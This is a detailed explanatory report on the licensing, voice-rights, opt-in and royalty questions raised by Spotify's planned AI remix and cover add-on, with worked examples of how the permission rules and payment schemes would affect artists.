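| New recording in a generic AI voice | No permission needed for the output if every sound is new | Permission needed, unless the compulsory licence for covers applies | No claim unless listeners recognise a real person |
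| New recording in a famous singer's voice | No permission needed for the output if every sound is new | Permission needed, unless the compulsory licence for covers applies | The famous singer's permission needed in Tennessee and probably in several other states |

Spotify could not safely rely on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could qualify as fair use, largely because it commented on the original. A subscriber who wants to add a dance beat to a song is usually not commenting on it, and Spotify would be charging for something that rights holders already license.

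### Why the standard licence for covers is not enough

US law already lets musicians cover a song without its owner's permission. Under section 115 of US copyright law, once a song has been released on a recording with the owner's permission, anyone can get a compulsory licence to make and distribute a new recording of it. The songwriter receives a royalty, and either the parties negotiate the rate or a federal panel, the Copyright Royalty Judges, sets it. *Mechanical Rights*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, explains that the owner cannot opt out. Whitney Houston could have released her recording of "I Will Always Love You" under this licence even if Dolly Parton had objected.

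Section 115(a)(2) allows the new performer to rearrange the song to suit their style, but not to alter its "basic melody or fundamental character". The House committee saw a practical need for arrangements but did not want people to use the licence to distort or travesty the music, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*.

Nobody has drawn a precise line between the two. According to the University of Oregon chapter, no hard-and-fast rules determine when an arrangement changes a song's fundamental character, and Martinez (2009), in *The Phonorecord Compulsory License Statute and the Unresolved 'Arrangement Privilege'*, argued that parts of section 115 had never been clearly defined. Musicians often release covers in new genres, so a faster version of the folk song with the same tune and words would probably qualify. A cheerful dance version of a song about a death in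 the family might not, and a version with a new chorus melody almost certainly would not. Spotify's software would have to assess this for every request, whereas a human band does so once per recording.

The US Copyright Office ruled in 2006 that phone ringtones could qualify for the licence. Its main test was whether a ringtone only played part of the song or changed it enough to become an original derivative work, which the licence would not cover. A fan-made version with a lot of new music looks more like a derivative work. Spotify could reply that a machine-made arrangement has no human author and so cannot be an original work in the legal sense. That argument might satisfy the ringtone test, but the licence would still bar changes to the song's fundamental character.

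The compulsory licence has other limits. It does not let anyone copy a recording without the recording owner's permission, so it cannot cover the dance version with the original vocal. It covers making and distributing recordings but not public performance, which streaming also involves. An applicant's main purpose must be to distribute recordings to the public for private use, and a version that a subscriber makes only for themselves might not meet that condition. The licence also applies only in the United States.

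The compulsory licence is meant to let people use a song without the songwriter's agreement. Even where Spotify could use it, doing so would conflict with the company's promise to include only participating songwriters.

A negotiated licence can cover all of this in one contract. The parties can choose the songs and countries, agree on which changes to allow and set a price. Spotify also has a strong financial reason to get a licence before launching the service. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, provided the owner registered the copyright in time. A tool offering 1,000 unlicensed songs could expose the company behind it to up to $150 million in damages.

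### When a song has several writers

Many songs have more than one writer, and co-writers may disagree about allowing AI versions. Under US law's default rules, which a contract can change, people who write a song together own it jointly in equal shares. Each can use the song or grant a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owners free to license others, without the co-writers' consent, but must share the profits. An exclusive licence needs every co-writer's consent. If the folk song has two writers and one licenses it non-exclusively to Spotify for $1,000, she owes the other $500.

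In practice, publishers usually license only the share of a song they represent, which is called fractional licensing. If Universal's publishing arm represents 60% of a song, Kobalt 25% and a small publisher 15%, Spotify's agreements with Universal and Kobalt would leave 15% unlicensed, and the add-on could not safely include the song. Even the writer with the smallest share can therefore hold up a version that everyone else wants.

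One reason for the practice is that co-writers and their publishers often agree to license only their own parts of a song. Another is that a publisher that licensed the whole song would have to collect and pass on money for writers it does not represent. A third is that many countries require every co-owner's consent, so a licence from one writer might be valid for Spotify's service in New York but not in Paris.

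In 2016 the US Justice Department told ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American organisations that license public performances for songwriters, that their licences had to cover whole songs. BMI went to court, and in December 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that BMI's settlement with the government allowed fractional licences. The case concerned performance licences and left both the default rule for co-owners and the industry's usual practice unchanged.

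If a singer agrees to an AI remix and her co-writer refuses, her agreement could be enough to license the song right in the United States, unless a contract requires the co-writer's consent. Spotify would probably still have to leave the song out, because its promise covers songwriters as well as artists, and a publisher that owns only a share of the song would be unlikely to license all of it.

Recordings usually have fewer owners, because performers often transfer their rights to a label. The label can then license a remix under copyright law even if the singer objects, unless her contract gives her a veto. Spotify has promised to make participation opt-in, which would give performers a choice that copyright law often does not. Permission is simplest when a musician writes alone and releases her own work, because she may control the copyrights in both the song and the recording.

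### Who controls a singer's voice

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the sound of the voice. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of a person's name, image or other recognisable features. Protection for voices varies from state to state.

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and she refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled for Midler under California law, holding that a company could be liable for deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's recording, so the case closely resembles a new AI recording in a famous voice. However, the ruling was about an advertisement, and it is less clear how it would apply to a track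 that people play for its own sake.

Singers have a weaker claim when a company uses their actual recording with the label's permission. Debra Laws sued Sony after her label licensed a sample of her singing for a Jennifer Lopez single. In 2006 the same appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode her state claims, because Sony had used a licensed recording and had not imitated her. A singer who objects to a licensed dance remix of her vocal could lose for the same reason.

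Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, addresses AI directly. It protects a voice that is readily identifiable with a particular person, whether real or simulated. A company can be liable if it makes such a voice available to the public knowing that it lacks permission. The law also covers distributors of software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice without authorisation. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

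Other states have narrower or differently worded rules. Since January 2025, Illinois has banned knowingly distributing unauthorised digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of people. California restricts contracts that let companies replace a performer's work with a replica, and New York has limited some replicas of dead performers since 2021. A national service such as Spotify would have to satisfy the strictest of these laws or vary its tool by state.

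The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in a July 2024 report. It found existing laws inadequate, narrow and inconsistent, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. The Office proposed protecting everyone, famous or not, and letting people license their replicas but not sign away the right permanently. It did not recommend protecting artistic style. Under that approach, a subscriber could ask for a breathy folk vocal, but not for a recognisable copy of a particular singer's voice without her permission.

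In 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn). The song showed a gap in copyright law, because it was not a cover and section 114(b) permits imitation. YouTube said the takedown notice it received concerned a sample in the track.

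#### The NO FAKES Act

Blackburn, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, are leading sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right in a person's voice and visual likeness. Coons introduced the current version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026), and sent it to the full Senate six days later. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to advance it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico.

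The bill was still not law in early December 2026. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it. Spotify therefore has to plan its launch around state law while preparing for a possible federal law.

Coons and Blackburn drafted a substitute text with stricter rules for licences. A living adult singer would have to sign personally, whereas the version introduced in May also accepted an authorised representative's signature. The licence could last no more than ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the replica's planned uses. For singers under 18, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. A label could not just include its artists' voices in a general licence to Spotify. These rules would not apply where a union agreement already covered digital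 replicas.

Under the same text, an artist who let a licence expire might not be able to remove all fan-made versions, because existing recordings could stay in use if that was consistent with the licence. The artist would therefore need to negotiate what happens to them before signing.

The bill treats remixes differently from imitations. Its definition of a digital replica includes a singer's real performance if someone has materially altered its fundamental character, but excludes remixing "authorized by the copyright holder", who is usually the label. The label's permission would therefore probably be enough under the bill for a dance version that keeps the original vocal. A singer who wanted a veto would need one in her contract or from Spotify's opt-in rule.

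The rules for dead singers matter too, because subscribers are likely to request those singers. Under the substitute text, the right lasts ten years after death, and heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they show authorised public use of the voice. Because Houston died in 2012, more than ten years ago, her estate could register within 90 days of the law taking effect. It could cite the continued sale of her recordings as evidence of use.

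Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, opposed the bill for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. The bill exempts parody, commentary and news reporting, but an online service must remove disputed material quickly after a complaint to avoid liability. In the version introduced in May, the service would then have to wait at least 14 days after the uploader's reply before restoring the material. A lawful parody could be offline when people most want to hear it. This objection is strongest for sites where anyone can upload anything, and weaker for a tool that uses only voices whose owners have already agreed.

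Donaldson reports that the federal bill would preserve the ELVIS Act and other state laws that existed by 2 January 2025, so Spotify would still have to comply with them.

### Permission in Europe

European songwriters have a stronger right than American ones to object to what a fan does with their work. Moral rights protect an author's personal connection to a work, separately from the right to earn money from it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets an author object to a distortion or other change that would harm their honour or reputation. The United States has joined the treaty, but its copyright statute explicitly gives a right of this kind only to creators of certain visual art.

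In France, authors cannot sell this right and generally cannot waive it, and it passes to their heirs. A French songwriter could license AI remixes and still object to a cheerful dance version of her song about a death in the family. British authors can waive the right in writing, so a publisher could ask for a waiver as part of the deal. Many European countries also give performers a moral right in their recorded performances. Letting artists block certain subjects or styles before the software generates anything would be more useful to Spotify in Europe than in the United States.

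Labels in Europe have similar control over remixes. In a dispute over a two-second drum sample from the German group Kraftwerk, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a label could stop others from using even a very short extract, unless they had changed it so much that listeners would not recognise it. So the dance version would need the label's permission in Germany as well as in the US. The US compulsory licence has no EU-wide equivalent. Songwriters' collecting societies license ordinary covers, but a substantial adaptation generally needs the songwriter's consent.

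Voice protection is less uniform because European countries rely mainly on national laws about personality, privacy and unfair competition. German courts, for example, have treated the voice as part of a person's general right of personality. A company offering a tool across Europe would still need the famous singer's consent to avoid checking these laws country by country.

### Training a model and releasing its output

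A licence to release remixes does not automatically allow a company to train its AI on the same songs. Training involves copying many recordings to adjust a model's settings. When a subscriber later picks a song, the software copies that song again to analyse it, and Spotify streams the result to listeners. A contract can allow some of these steps and forbid others.

For example, the folk singer might let Spotify make remixes of one recording but refuse to let it train a general music generator on that recording. Spotify could comply by training its generator on other music and using her recording only when a subscriber selected it. She might instead license her catalogue for training but not allow anyone to publish versions of her songs. If a subscriber asked for one, her permission to train would not make it legal to release the result.

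The distinction matters most when an artist leaves the programme. Spotify can remove a song from the add-on's menu in seconds, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from that song, and retraining a large model is expensive. Before agreeing, artists would need to know whether leaving also ends the use of their recordings in future training. Spotify and Universal did not say in their May announcement whether the licences covered training.

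US companies sometimes argue that training needs no permission because it is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted versions of that argument in cases about books, but for different reasons and with limits. A month earlier, the Copyright Office had concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It was more sceptical about commercial models whose output competes with the works they learned from. The major labels made similar objections when they sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in 2024. EU law has an exception for copying works to analyse them by computer, but rights holders can opt out of it for commercial uses.

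With a licence that covers training, Spotify would not need to rely on these arguments, but the licence would not settle what fans may do with the output or whether they own it.

### Who owns the fan-made version?

A subscriber who types "make this a house track at 124 beats a minute" would probably own no copyright in the result, because US copyright protects only human authorship. In a January 2025 report on whether AI output can be copyrighted, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors of the output. It treated most prompts as instructions that express ideas, which copyright does not protect. Revising the prompt 50 times does not change this, because copyright protects creative expression, not effort.

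People can own what they create themselves. If the subscriber sang a new harmony and Spotify's tool added it to the track, she could own the harmony. She might also own her selection or arrangement of several AI-generated sections if it was creative, but not the sections themselves. Choosing the better of two finished remixes would probably not give her a claim. The Office said that each case depends on its facts and that existing law could handle them.

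Even when a person contributes to a remix or cover, copyright in the derivative work covers only the new material, and it does not cover any part that uses someone else's work unlawfully. A person who records a cover under the compulsory licence cannot claim copyright in the arrangement without the song owner's express consent. The subscriber's harmony would therefore give her no control over the folk song or the original vocal.

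If the subscriber does not own the new parts, Spotify and the label do not automatically own them either. In the United States, an AI-generated synthesiser line with no human author may have no copyright owner, so another musician could copy it without infringement. They still could not copy the whole remix, because it contains the singer's recording and the songwriter's tune.

Contracts can settle many practical questions that copyright leaves open. Spotify could require subscribers to give up any rights in their contributions, forbid them to publish the versions elsewhere, or reserve the power to delete them. It could also promise a label or songwriter a share of the money from a track that nobody fully owns. These terms would bind the people who accepted them, but they could not create a copyright in the synthesiser line that Spotify could enforce against anyone else.

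## Which companies and artists have agreed to take part?

By early December 2026, Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe had licensed music to Spotify for the add-on. Sony and Warner, the other two major labels, had not announced agreements. The four deals make millions of songs eligible, but each song's artists and songwriters still have to agree, and the companies have not announced the names of any who have.

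### The four agreements

| Partner | Date (2026) | Rights | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 21 May | Recordings and songs | Artists on Universal's labels and songwriters at its publishing arm |
| Merlin | 4 August | Recordings | Artists on labels that license Spotify through Merlin, whose network has 30,000 labels |
| Kobalt | 13 August | Songs | Kobalt's songwriters |
| Believe, with TuneCore | 20 October | Recordings; song rights not specified | Artists and labels that work with either company |

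Universal's agreement is the only one that Spotify has described as covering both recorded music and publishing. The host of On Point's June 2026 radio discussion *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* named Taylor Swift, Kendrick Lamar, Elton John and Bob Dylan among Universal's artists and said that Spotify users would be able to alter millions of songs. Millions is the number Universal could license, and how many of those songs the add-on includes will depend on who opts in.

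Universal does not control both the songs and the recordings of everyone on that list. It bought Dylan's songs in 2020, but Sony bought his recordings in 2021. Universal's licence could therefore let a subscriber make an entirely new recording of "Blowin' in the Wind", but a remix of Dylan's own recording would need Sony's agreement. Spotify has not explained who opts in when a writer has sold a song. It has promised to include only participating songwriters, which suggests that Dylan would decide, even though Universal owns his songs.

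Merlin's members represent 15% of the global recorded-music market, according to the August announcement by Spotify and Merlin. They include independent labels such as Domino, Sub Pop and Warp, and distributors such as Symphonic. In the announcement, Spotify and Merlin let artists "on labels under Merlin's Spotify agreement" choose whether to take part, so a member that licenses its music to Spotify separately might not be covered. Merlin's members mostly deal in recordings, so Spotify would still need a publisher's licence for the songs.

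Kobalt can supply some of those licences. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal and Merlin deals, Spotify inks agreement with Kobalt* (2026) describes the agreement as Spotify's first for the tool with a publisher outside Universal, and says Kobalt looks after more than a million songs. Kobalt sold its recorded-music business to Sony in 2021, so it has few recordings to offer. In the joint announcement, Spotify's head of music, Charlie Hellman, said publishers are essential partners because covers and remixes "begin with the song".

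The Merlin and Kobalt deals can apply to the same song. Bonk gives Phoebe Bridgers as an example of an artist whose songs Kobalt publishes. Her 2020 album *Punisher* came out on Dead Oceans, which belongs to the Secretly group, a Merlin member. Spotify may therefore already have a route to both the recording and publishing rights for the songs that Bridgers wrote alone. For songs she co-wrote, her collaborators' publishers would also need to agree. Nobody has reported that Bridgers has opted in.

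Believe's agreement applies only to remixes and covers, not entirely new works. Hypebot reports that each fan-made version will link to the original track and artist. *Believe klinkt sich bei KI-Remixen von Spotify ein* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said the deal would encourage fans to remix inside Spotify's controlled platform. His wording suggests that fans' versions would stay on Spotify, but he did not say whether subscribers could download them.

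Some of the simplest cases could come from Believe's subsidiary TuneCore, where musicians who write alone and release their own recordings can agree to take part without consulting anyone else.

### What is missing without Sony and Warner

Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October, according to the *Financial Times* report, and neither had announced a deal by early December. On 25 November the German trade magazine *MusikWoche* published Schwarzkopp (2026), *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an* ("Spotify CFO hints at problem with AI remix tool"). The CFO, Christian Luiga, was speaking at a Morgan Stanley conference. The headline does not identify the problem, so it is not evidence that the talks with the labels have stalled.

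Sony owns the labels that released Dolly Parton's and Whitney Houston's recordings of "I Will Always Love You". Without a Sony deal, Spotify could not let subscribers remix either recording, even if Parton and Houston's estate wanted to take part.

The lack of agreements with Sony and Warner also limits which songs by Universal's artists Spotify can use. Sony and Warner own two of the world's largest music publishers, and a singer on a Universal label may write with people whose songs those publishers represent. If Sony's publishing arm represents even a small share of a Universal singer's hit, Spotify could not safely offer the song without Sony's agreement.

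### How artists opt in

A label or publisher first licenses its catalogue, and each artist then decides whether to take part. Music Business Worldwide describes the Merlin deal this way.

Believe and TuneCore have published the most detail about the second stage, which they split into two steps. They first ask artists and labels whether they want to be considered for AI programmes. Those who say yes receive information about the Spotify partnership and decide separately whether to join it. Hypebot stresses that agreeing to be considered does not enrol anyone in Spotify's tool.

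This procedure keeps musicians from joining by accident, but it could exclude some who would have accepted Spotify's offer. A singer might say no to the first question because she does not want companies training song generators on her voice. She would then never see an offer she might have liked, one limited to remixes.

Kobalt and Spotify have not explained how songwriters will opt in, or what happens when a song has several writers with different publishers. According to Music Business Worldwide, Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, covers only songs for which Kobalt controls all of the mechanical rights (the rights to copy and distribute the song). Spotify could use the same rule, which avoids disputes with other publishers but leaves out many co-written songs. It could include more of them by combining licences from several publishers.

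In late May, eWEEK's *Spotify, UMG Deal Sets Up Paid AI Music Remix Tool* (2026) noted that Spotify and Universal had not disclosed the participating artists, the opt-in process or the terms for withdrawing. Believe has since described its opt-in process, but the rules for withdrawing remain unknown. Those rules matter to artists because they could determine whether any fan-made versions saved to other listeners' playlists disappear or stay available after an artist leaves.

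### A song with five writers and two producers

Tatiana Cirisano, who leads music strategy at the research firm MIDiA, broadly welcomed the tool but said on On Point that opting in could become complicated. Spotify and Universal are both MIDiA clients. One pop song might have five songwriters and two producers, she said, and all of them would need to opt in, though some would probably not be signed to Universal.

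Suppose that Spotify does need all seven to agree, and that each agrees with probability *p*, whatever the others decide. The chance that the song becomes available is *p* multiplied by itself seven times:

P(song available) = *p*⁷

If a song needs the agreement of seven people, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the song has a 48% chance of being available. If each has an 80% chance, that falls to 21%. For 90% of such songs to be available, each person would need about a 98.5% chance of agreeing. These numbers are only illustrative, because Spotify has not disclosed whose agreement it will require, and nobody has published the share of artists or songwriters who agree.

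The rule may require fewer people to agree. Producers often transfer their rights in a recording to the label, and they own part of the song only if they helped write it. Spotify might then need only the five writers, one of whom was also the singer. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, the song would be available 59% of the time; at 80%, it would be available 33% of the time.

People who work together also tend to influence one another. Several writers might follow the advice of the same publisher, or a singer might persuade her collaborators. If the other six always followed the singer, and she had a 90% chance of agreeing, the song would have a 90% chance of being available.

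However, the calculation assumes all seven have been asked. If one writer's publisher has no agreement with Spotify, the song may be unavailable even if that writer is willing. Spotify therefore has to persuade both the remaining companies and the individual contributors.

Requiring everyone's agreement would favour songs with few contributors. Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" alone, whereas a recent pop hit may have half a dozen writers. Even if older and younger musicians were equally willing to take part, the add-on could have a higher proportion of older songs, folk songs and songs by performers who write their own material.

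### Limits on what fans may change

Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told the trade publication Music Ally that songwriters were "generally inclined [to opt in] but with strings attached", according to RouteNote. Other songwriters saw AI as a threat to their craft. Hubert has a commercial interest in the deal, so his admission that many songwriters have reservations is more informative than his view that they generally favour it.

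Some artists will probably set conditions on how their lyrics can be changed. Cirisano said on On Point that some would accept certain kinds of changes to their words but not others. As a deliberately silly example, she imagined a fan rewriting a Billie Eilish song to be about loving meat, which Eilish, who is vegan, might dislike. One of the Universal-linked patents contains almost the same example.

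Christopher Wares, who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, said in the same broadcast that the tool's value to artists would depend partly on how much control they kept over their voice, image and likeness after opting in. A singer might be happy for fans to add a house beat to her vocal but not to use her voice for someone else's song. A single opt-in covering all uses would force her to accept or refuse both.

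Hubert said in the August announcement that Spotify's tools had "intentional guardrails", but he did not list them. Cirisano expected the tool to launch with a limited catalogue and some restrictions, although she called this a hunch.

Letting contributors rule out specific uses could make more music available, even though each restriction limits what subscribers can do with it. In the example of seven contributors, if a ban on new lyrics raised each person's chance of agreeing from 80% to 90%, the song's chance of being available would rise from 21% to 48%.

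If contributors to a song set different limits, a fan-made version would have to satisfy all of them. If one writer ruled out new lyrics, another ruled out changes of genre and the singer ruled out other voices, subscribers could do little more than adjust the tempo. Spotify would also have to explain to paying subscribers why a request that worked for one song failed for another.

### Veterans, current stars and named artists

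A single unnamed source told the *Financial Times* that today's major stars have been harder to sign up than some veteran acts, Music Business Worldwide reported. The claim does not include how many artists in either group have agreed, but it is plausible because the two groups have different reasons to take part.

Söderström made the case to older artists at the Goldman Sachs conference in September. He said that musicians from the 1980s or 1990s who wanted to earn more from an old song had to hope that another artist would cover or remix it, but with the add-on they could hope that all their fans would. Current stars need this help less, and fan-made versions might compete for attention with their new singles. A recent hit may also need agreement from more people than an old one.

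Olivia Rodrigo, who records for Universal, is the most prominent musician whose views on AI appeared in coverage of the October report. She told *The Hollywood Reporter* that month, "I would never use AI in any of my music," and called this a "hard line". She was speaking about how she makes her own music and did not say whether she would let fans remix it, though it would be reasonable to expect her to refuse to take part in Spotify's tool.

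Some musicians are more positive in private. Cirisano said artists, whom she did not name, had told her they would rather engage with fans through remixes than make "get ready with me" videos or become influencers. Söderström said in August that the independent community's enthusiasm had been "striking", but he did not name any artists either, and the independent organisations that had signed were companies.

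Public evidence so far shows that some companies want to offer their artists the choice to take part, but there is little evidence of how many artists will accept. A list of the participating artists, or of the songs in the research preview, would be much better evidence.

### Can Spotify launch without everyone?

Söderström said in August that Spotify could start without all three major labels, and he does not expect every artist to join either. He pointed out that Spotify's streaming service started without significant parts of the world's music, and that acts such as The Beatles and Metallica took years to join, according to Music Business Worldwide.

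The comparison supports part of his argument. Spotify grew very large without the Beatles and Metallica, two of the most famous bands in rock, and both eventually joined. But they were individual exceptions, as Spotify had licences from all the major labels of the time when it announced its launch in 2008. Launching the add-on without Sony and Warner would leave a much larger gap.

Missing artists may also matter more to people making remixes than to people listening. A listener who couldn't find The Beatles in 2008 could still play thousands of other bands. Cirisano expects the add-on to appeal mainly to devoted fans, and a fan who wants to remix a particular singer's songs has little use for a catalogue that doesn't include them.

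Covers that combine two artists would be scarcer still. If 20% of artists opted in and their choices were independent, both artists would be willing in only 4% of possible pairs (0.2 × 0.2). If Spotify let subscribers choose a different singer for a song, many of the combinations they wanted would be unavailable.

A partial catalogue could still be enough for a research preview, because Spotify can begin with fans of the artists who have agreed. Söderström's argument is therefore more convincing about whether Spotify can start than about whether subscribers will find the first version worth paying for.

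### Does an opt-in give musicians a real choice?

Damon Krukowski, formerly of the band Galaxie 500, objects to how the companies reached these agreements. He is legislative director of United Musicians and Allied Workers, an American group that campaigns for musicians. He told On Point that the biggest companies in music were making decisions that would affect all musicians without consulting any of them, and that nobody he knew had been asked about the tool.

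Krukowski worries that Spotify and the major labels will turn fan remixing into a business on terms that musicians have no part in setting. He does not oppose remixing itself, and his organisation has not taken a position against the technology. He said that fans already speed up, slow down and rework songs on TikTok, and that unauthorised use did not threaten him. He also criticises how streaming services pay musicians.

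The host replied that artists could choose not to take part. Krukowski answered that musicians could opt out of streaming too, but not realistically. By his figure, streaming brings in 84% of recorded-music revenue in the United States, so a professional who leaves it gives up most of the market. He said that the major labels and Spotify had negotiated the terms of streaming, and that everyone else had to accept them or stay out.

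The host's reply is stronger than Krukowski allows, because a musician can decline the add-on and keep her recordings on Spotify. She would give up only what the add-on would have earned her, which is much less than she would lose by leaving streaming. Wares also argued that a licensed, opt-in service was better than unauthorised use, provided that artists understood what rights they were giving up.

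However, being able to refuse an offer does not give musicians any influence over its terms. A songwriter might agree to take part if new lyrics were banned, the payment were higher or withdrawing were easy, but she has no obvious way to ask for these terms except through her label or publisher. The announcements from Universal, Merlin and Kobalt do not mention any musicians' union or artists' organisation taking part in the negotiations. In June, Krukowski complained that musicians themselves were absent from the negotiations. Three later deals gave independent companies a chance to negotiate, and those companies may have represented their artists well, but the deals do not resolve his complaint.

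Refusing could also become harder if the add-on succeeds. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for artists' copyright, told *The Guardian* that the big question was whether fans could share their remixes. If they could, he feared that remixes would drown out other songs and put pressure on more musicians to join, as Newswav's *Better than AI slop and piracy* reported. All Spotify users will reportedly be able to play fan-made versions, so fans may well be able to share their remixes.

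The reported plan for Spotify's charts could add to that pressure. Two songs might have a million plays each, with only one of the artists taking part. If fans play remixes of that artist's song 100,000 times, and Spotify credits those plays to the original, it will rank above the song whose artist refused. The effect will be negligible if few people use the add-on, but an artist who wants to keep her place in the charts could find it difficult to stay out if fan-made versions become popular.

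Under the opt-in rule, musicians do not have to take part, at least at launch, contrary to Krukowski's claim. The rule does not address his objection that they had no say in the terms. Wares suggested that labels should make sure independent artists have a say, including through unions, which would address that objection more directly than another way to decline.

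## Who would be paid when a fan's version is played?

Spotify and its partners have promised to pay the artists and songwriters whose music fans rework, but they have not published how they will divide the money. According to PYMNTS's *Spotify Turns AI Fan Covers Into Artist Paychecks*, Spotify and Universal did not disclose the financial terms of their agreement. Executives' statements since May are consistent with several payment schemes. Depending on which one Spotify uses, the same remix could earn an artist a few extra dollars or many times as much, and other musicians could gain or lose money.

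### How Spotify pays for music now

Spotify pays royalties from a share of its revenue rather than a fixed price per play. According to its help page, it adds up its income from Premium subscriptions and advertising, then subtracts money it collects but cannot keep, such as taxes, card-processing fees and sales commissions. Roughly two-thirds of its music revenue goes into the royalty pool. In its guide for artists, Spotify says that about four-fifths of this money goes to recordings and one-fifth to songs.

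Each rights holder's payment depends on its "streamshare", meaning its fraction of all plays in one country in one month:

payment = royalty pool × (rights holder's plays ÷ all plays)

Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) gives the example of an artist with one in every 1,000 plays in Mexico, whose label or distributor receives $1 of every $1,000 in the Mexican royalty pool. Music that drew one in every million plays worldwide earned about $10,000 on average in 2024, when Spotify paid out more than $10 billion.

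Suppose a country's pool for one month is $700 and its listeners play 100,000 tracks. Artist A, who writes and records her own songs, gets 1,000 of those plays, so her music earns $7. If people play more music the next month but pay no more, each play is worth less. Every play of a fan-made version could therefore lower the value of all the others.

A's $7 consists of $5.60 for her recordings and $1.40 for her songs. The $5.60 goes to her label or distributor. Under a traditional contract, the label keeps most of it in return for marketing and other support, so A might receive $1.40 of it with a 25% royalty. Some labels split the money equally, in which case she might receive $2.80. A musician who uses only a distributor keeps nearly all of it after fees, which for A might be more than $5. If her label is still recovering an advance it paid her, she might receive nothing for now.

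The $1.40 for her songs passes through publishers and the collecting societies that gather royalties for songwriters. MIDiA estimated in 2024 that songwriters receive 68% of the publishing money, according to Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*. That would give A 95 cents. Five co-writers with equal shares would get 19 cents each.

The one-fifth share for songs is approximate. MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally* quotes Spotify as saying it paid about $5 billion over two years to publishers and organisations representing songwriters. Spotify paid out more than $21 billion in total for 2024 and 2025, so the songs' share was a little under a quarter.

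### What Spotify has said about the new money

In the May release, Spotify and Universal promised artists and songwriters income "on top of what they already earn on Spotify". This seems to mean that the add-on's subscribers would fund a new payment, separate from ordinary royalties.

Söderström described something different in September, when he said that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get", according to Music Business Worldwide. The shares add up to 100%, so one artist's share can rise only if others' shares fall. Those artists could still receive more money than before, but only if the add-on enlarged the pool enough.

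The *Financial Times* reported in October that royalties from fan-made remixes would go to the artists behind the original songs. This leaves open whether the money would come from the existing royalty pool.

Luiga, Spotify's finance chief, gave the most recent account in November. Schwarzkopp reports that he said plays of remixes would earn money from the pool like plays of any other song. Spotify would also charge for the feature, in a way that preserved its own margin and its partners'. He did not say whether the partners' share of that extra money would join the pool or go only to the artists whose songs fans had remixed. Schwarzkopp also reports that too few artists had opted in so far. Artists who cannot see the rates have less reason to agree.

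### What artist A would earn under each scheme

Suppose fans make versions of A's songs, listeners play those versions 500 times, and 20 people pay $4.50 each for the add-on. If Spotify passes on two-thirds of that $90, roughly the share it pays out of its other music revenue, rights holders receive $60. Spotify has not confirmed the price or the share.

If the pool stays at $700 and the fans' plays count towards it, A has 1,500 of 100,500 plays:

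$700 × 1,500 ÷ 100,500 = $10.45

A gains $3.45, and the other artists together lose $3.45. None of her extra income comes from the people who bought the add-on.

If the $60 joins the pool, A receives $760 × 1,500 ÷ 100,500 = $11.34. The other artists share the remaining $748.66, so they get $55.66 of the added $60 even though fans remixed only A's songs.

Spotify could instead put the $60 into a separate fund for remixed artists and pay for ordinary plays as before. A would then receive $67, and the others would keep their $693. Luiga's remarks are also consistent with a combination, in which plays of fans' versions earn money from the ordinary pool and remixed artists also receive the $60. A would then receive $70.45, and the others would receive $689.55.

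The last column of the table shows what happens if the 500 plays of fan-made versions replace plays of A's originals instead of adding to them.

| Payment scheme | A, with 500 extra plays | All other artists, with 500 extra plays | A, if the 500 plays replace her originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No add-on | $7.00 | $693.00 | – |
| Fixed pool of $700 | $10.45 | $689.55 | $7.00 |
| $60 joins the pool | $11.34 | $748.66 | $7.60 |
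| Separate $60 fund | $67.00 | $693.00 | $63.52 |
| Fixed pool plus separate $60 fund | $70.45 | $689.55 | $67.00 |

With a fixed pool, A gains nothing if her fans simply switch from her originals to remixes. With a separate fund, her ordinary royalties fall from $7 to $3.52 because she has only 500 of the 99,500 ordinary plays. She would be worse off if the fund paid her less than $3.48.

The $60 is unrealistically large compared with the pool. If 1% of Premium subscribers bought the add-on at $4.50 a month and Spotify passed on two-thirds, rights holders would receive about $110 million a year, or 1% of what Spotify paid the music industry in 2025. The same share of the example's pool would be $7. If that $7 joined the pool, the other artists would still gain a little, because they break even at $3.50.

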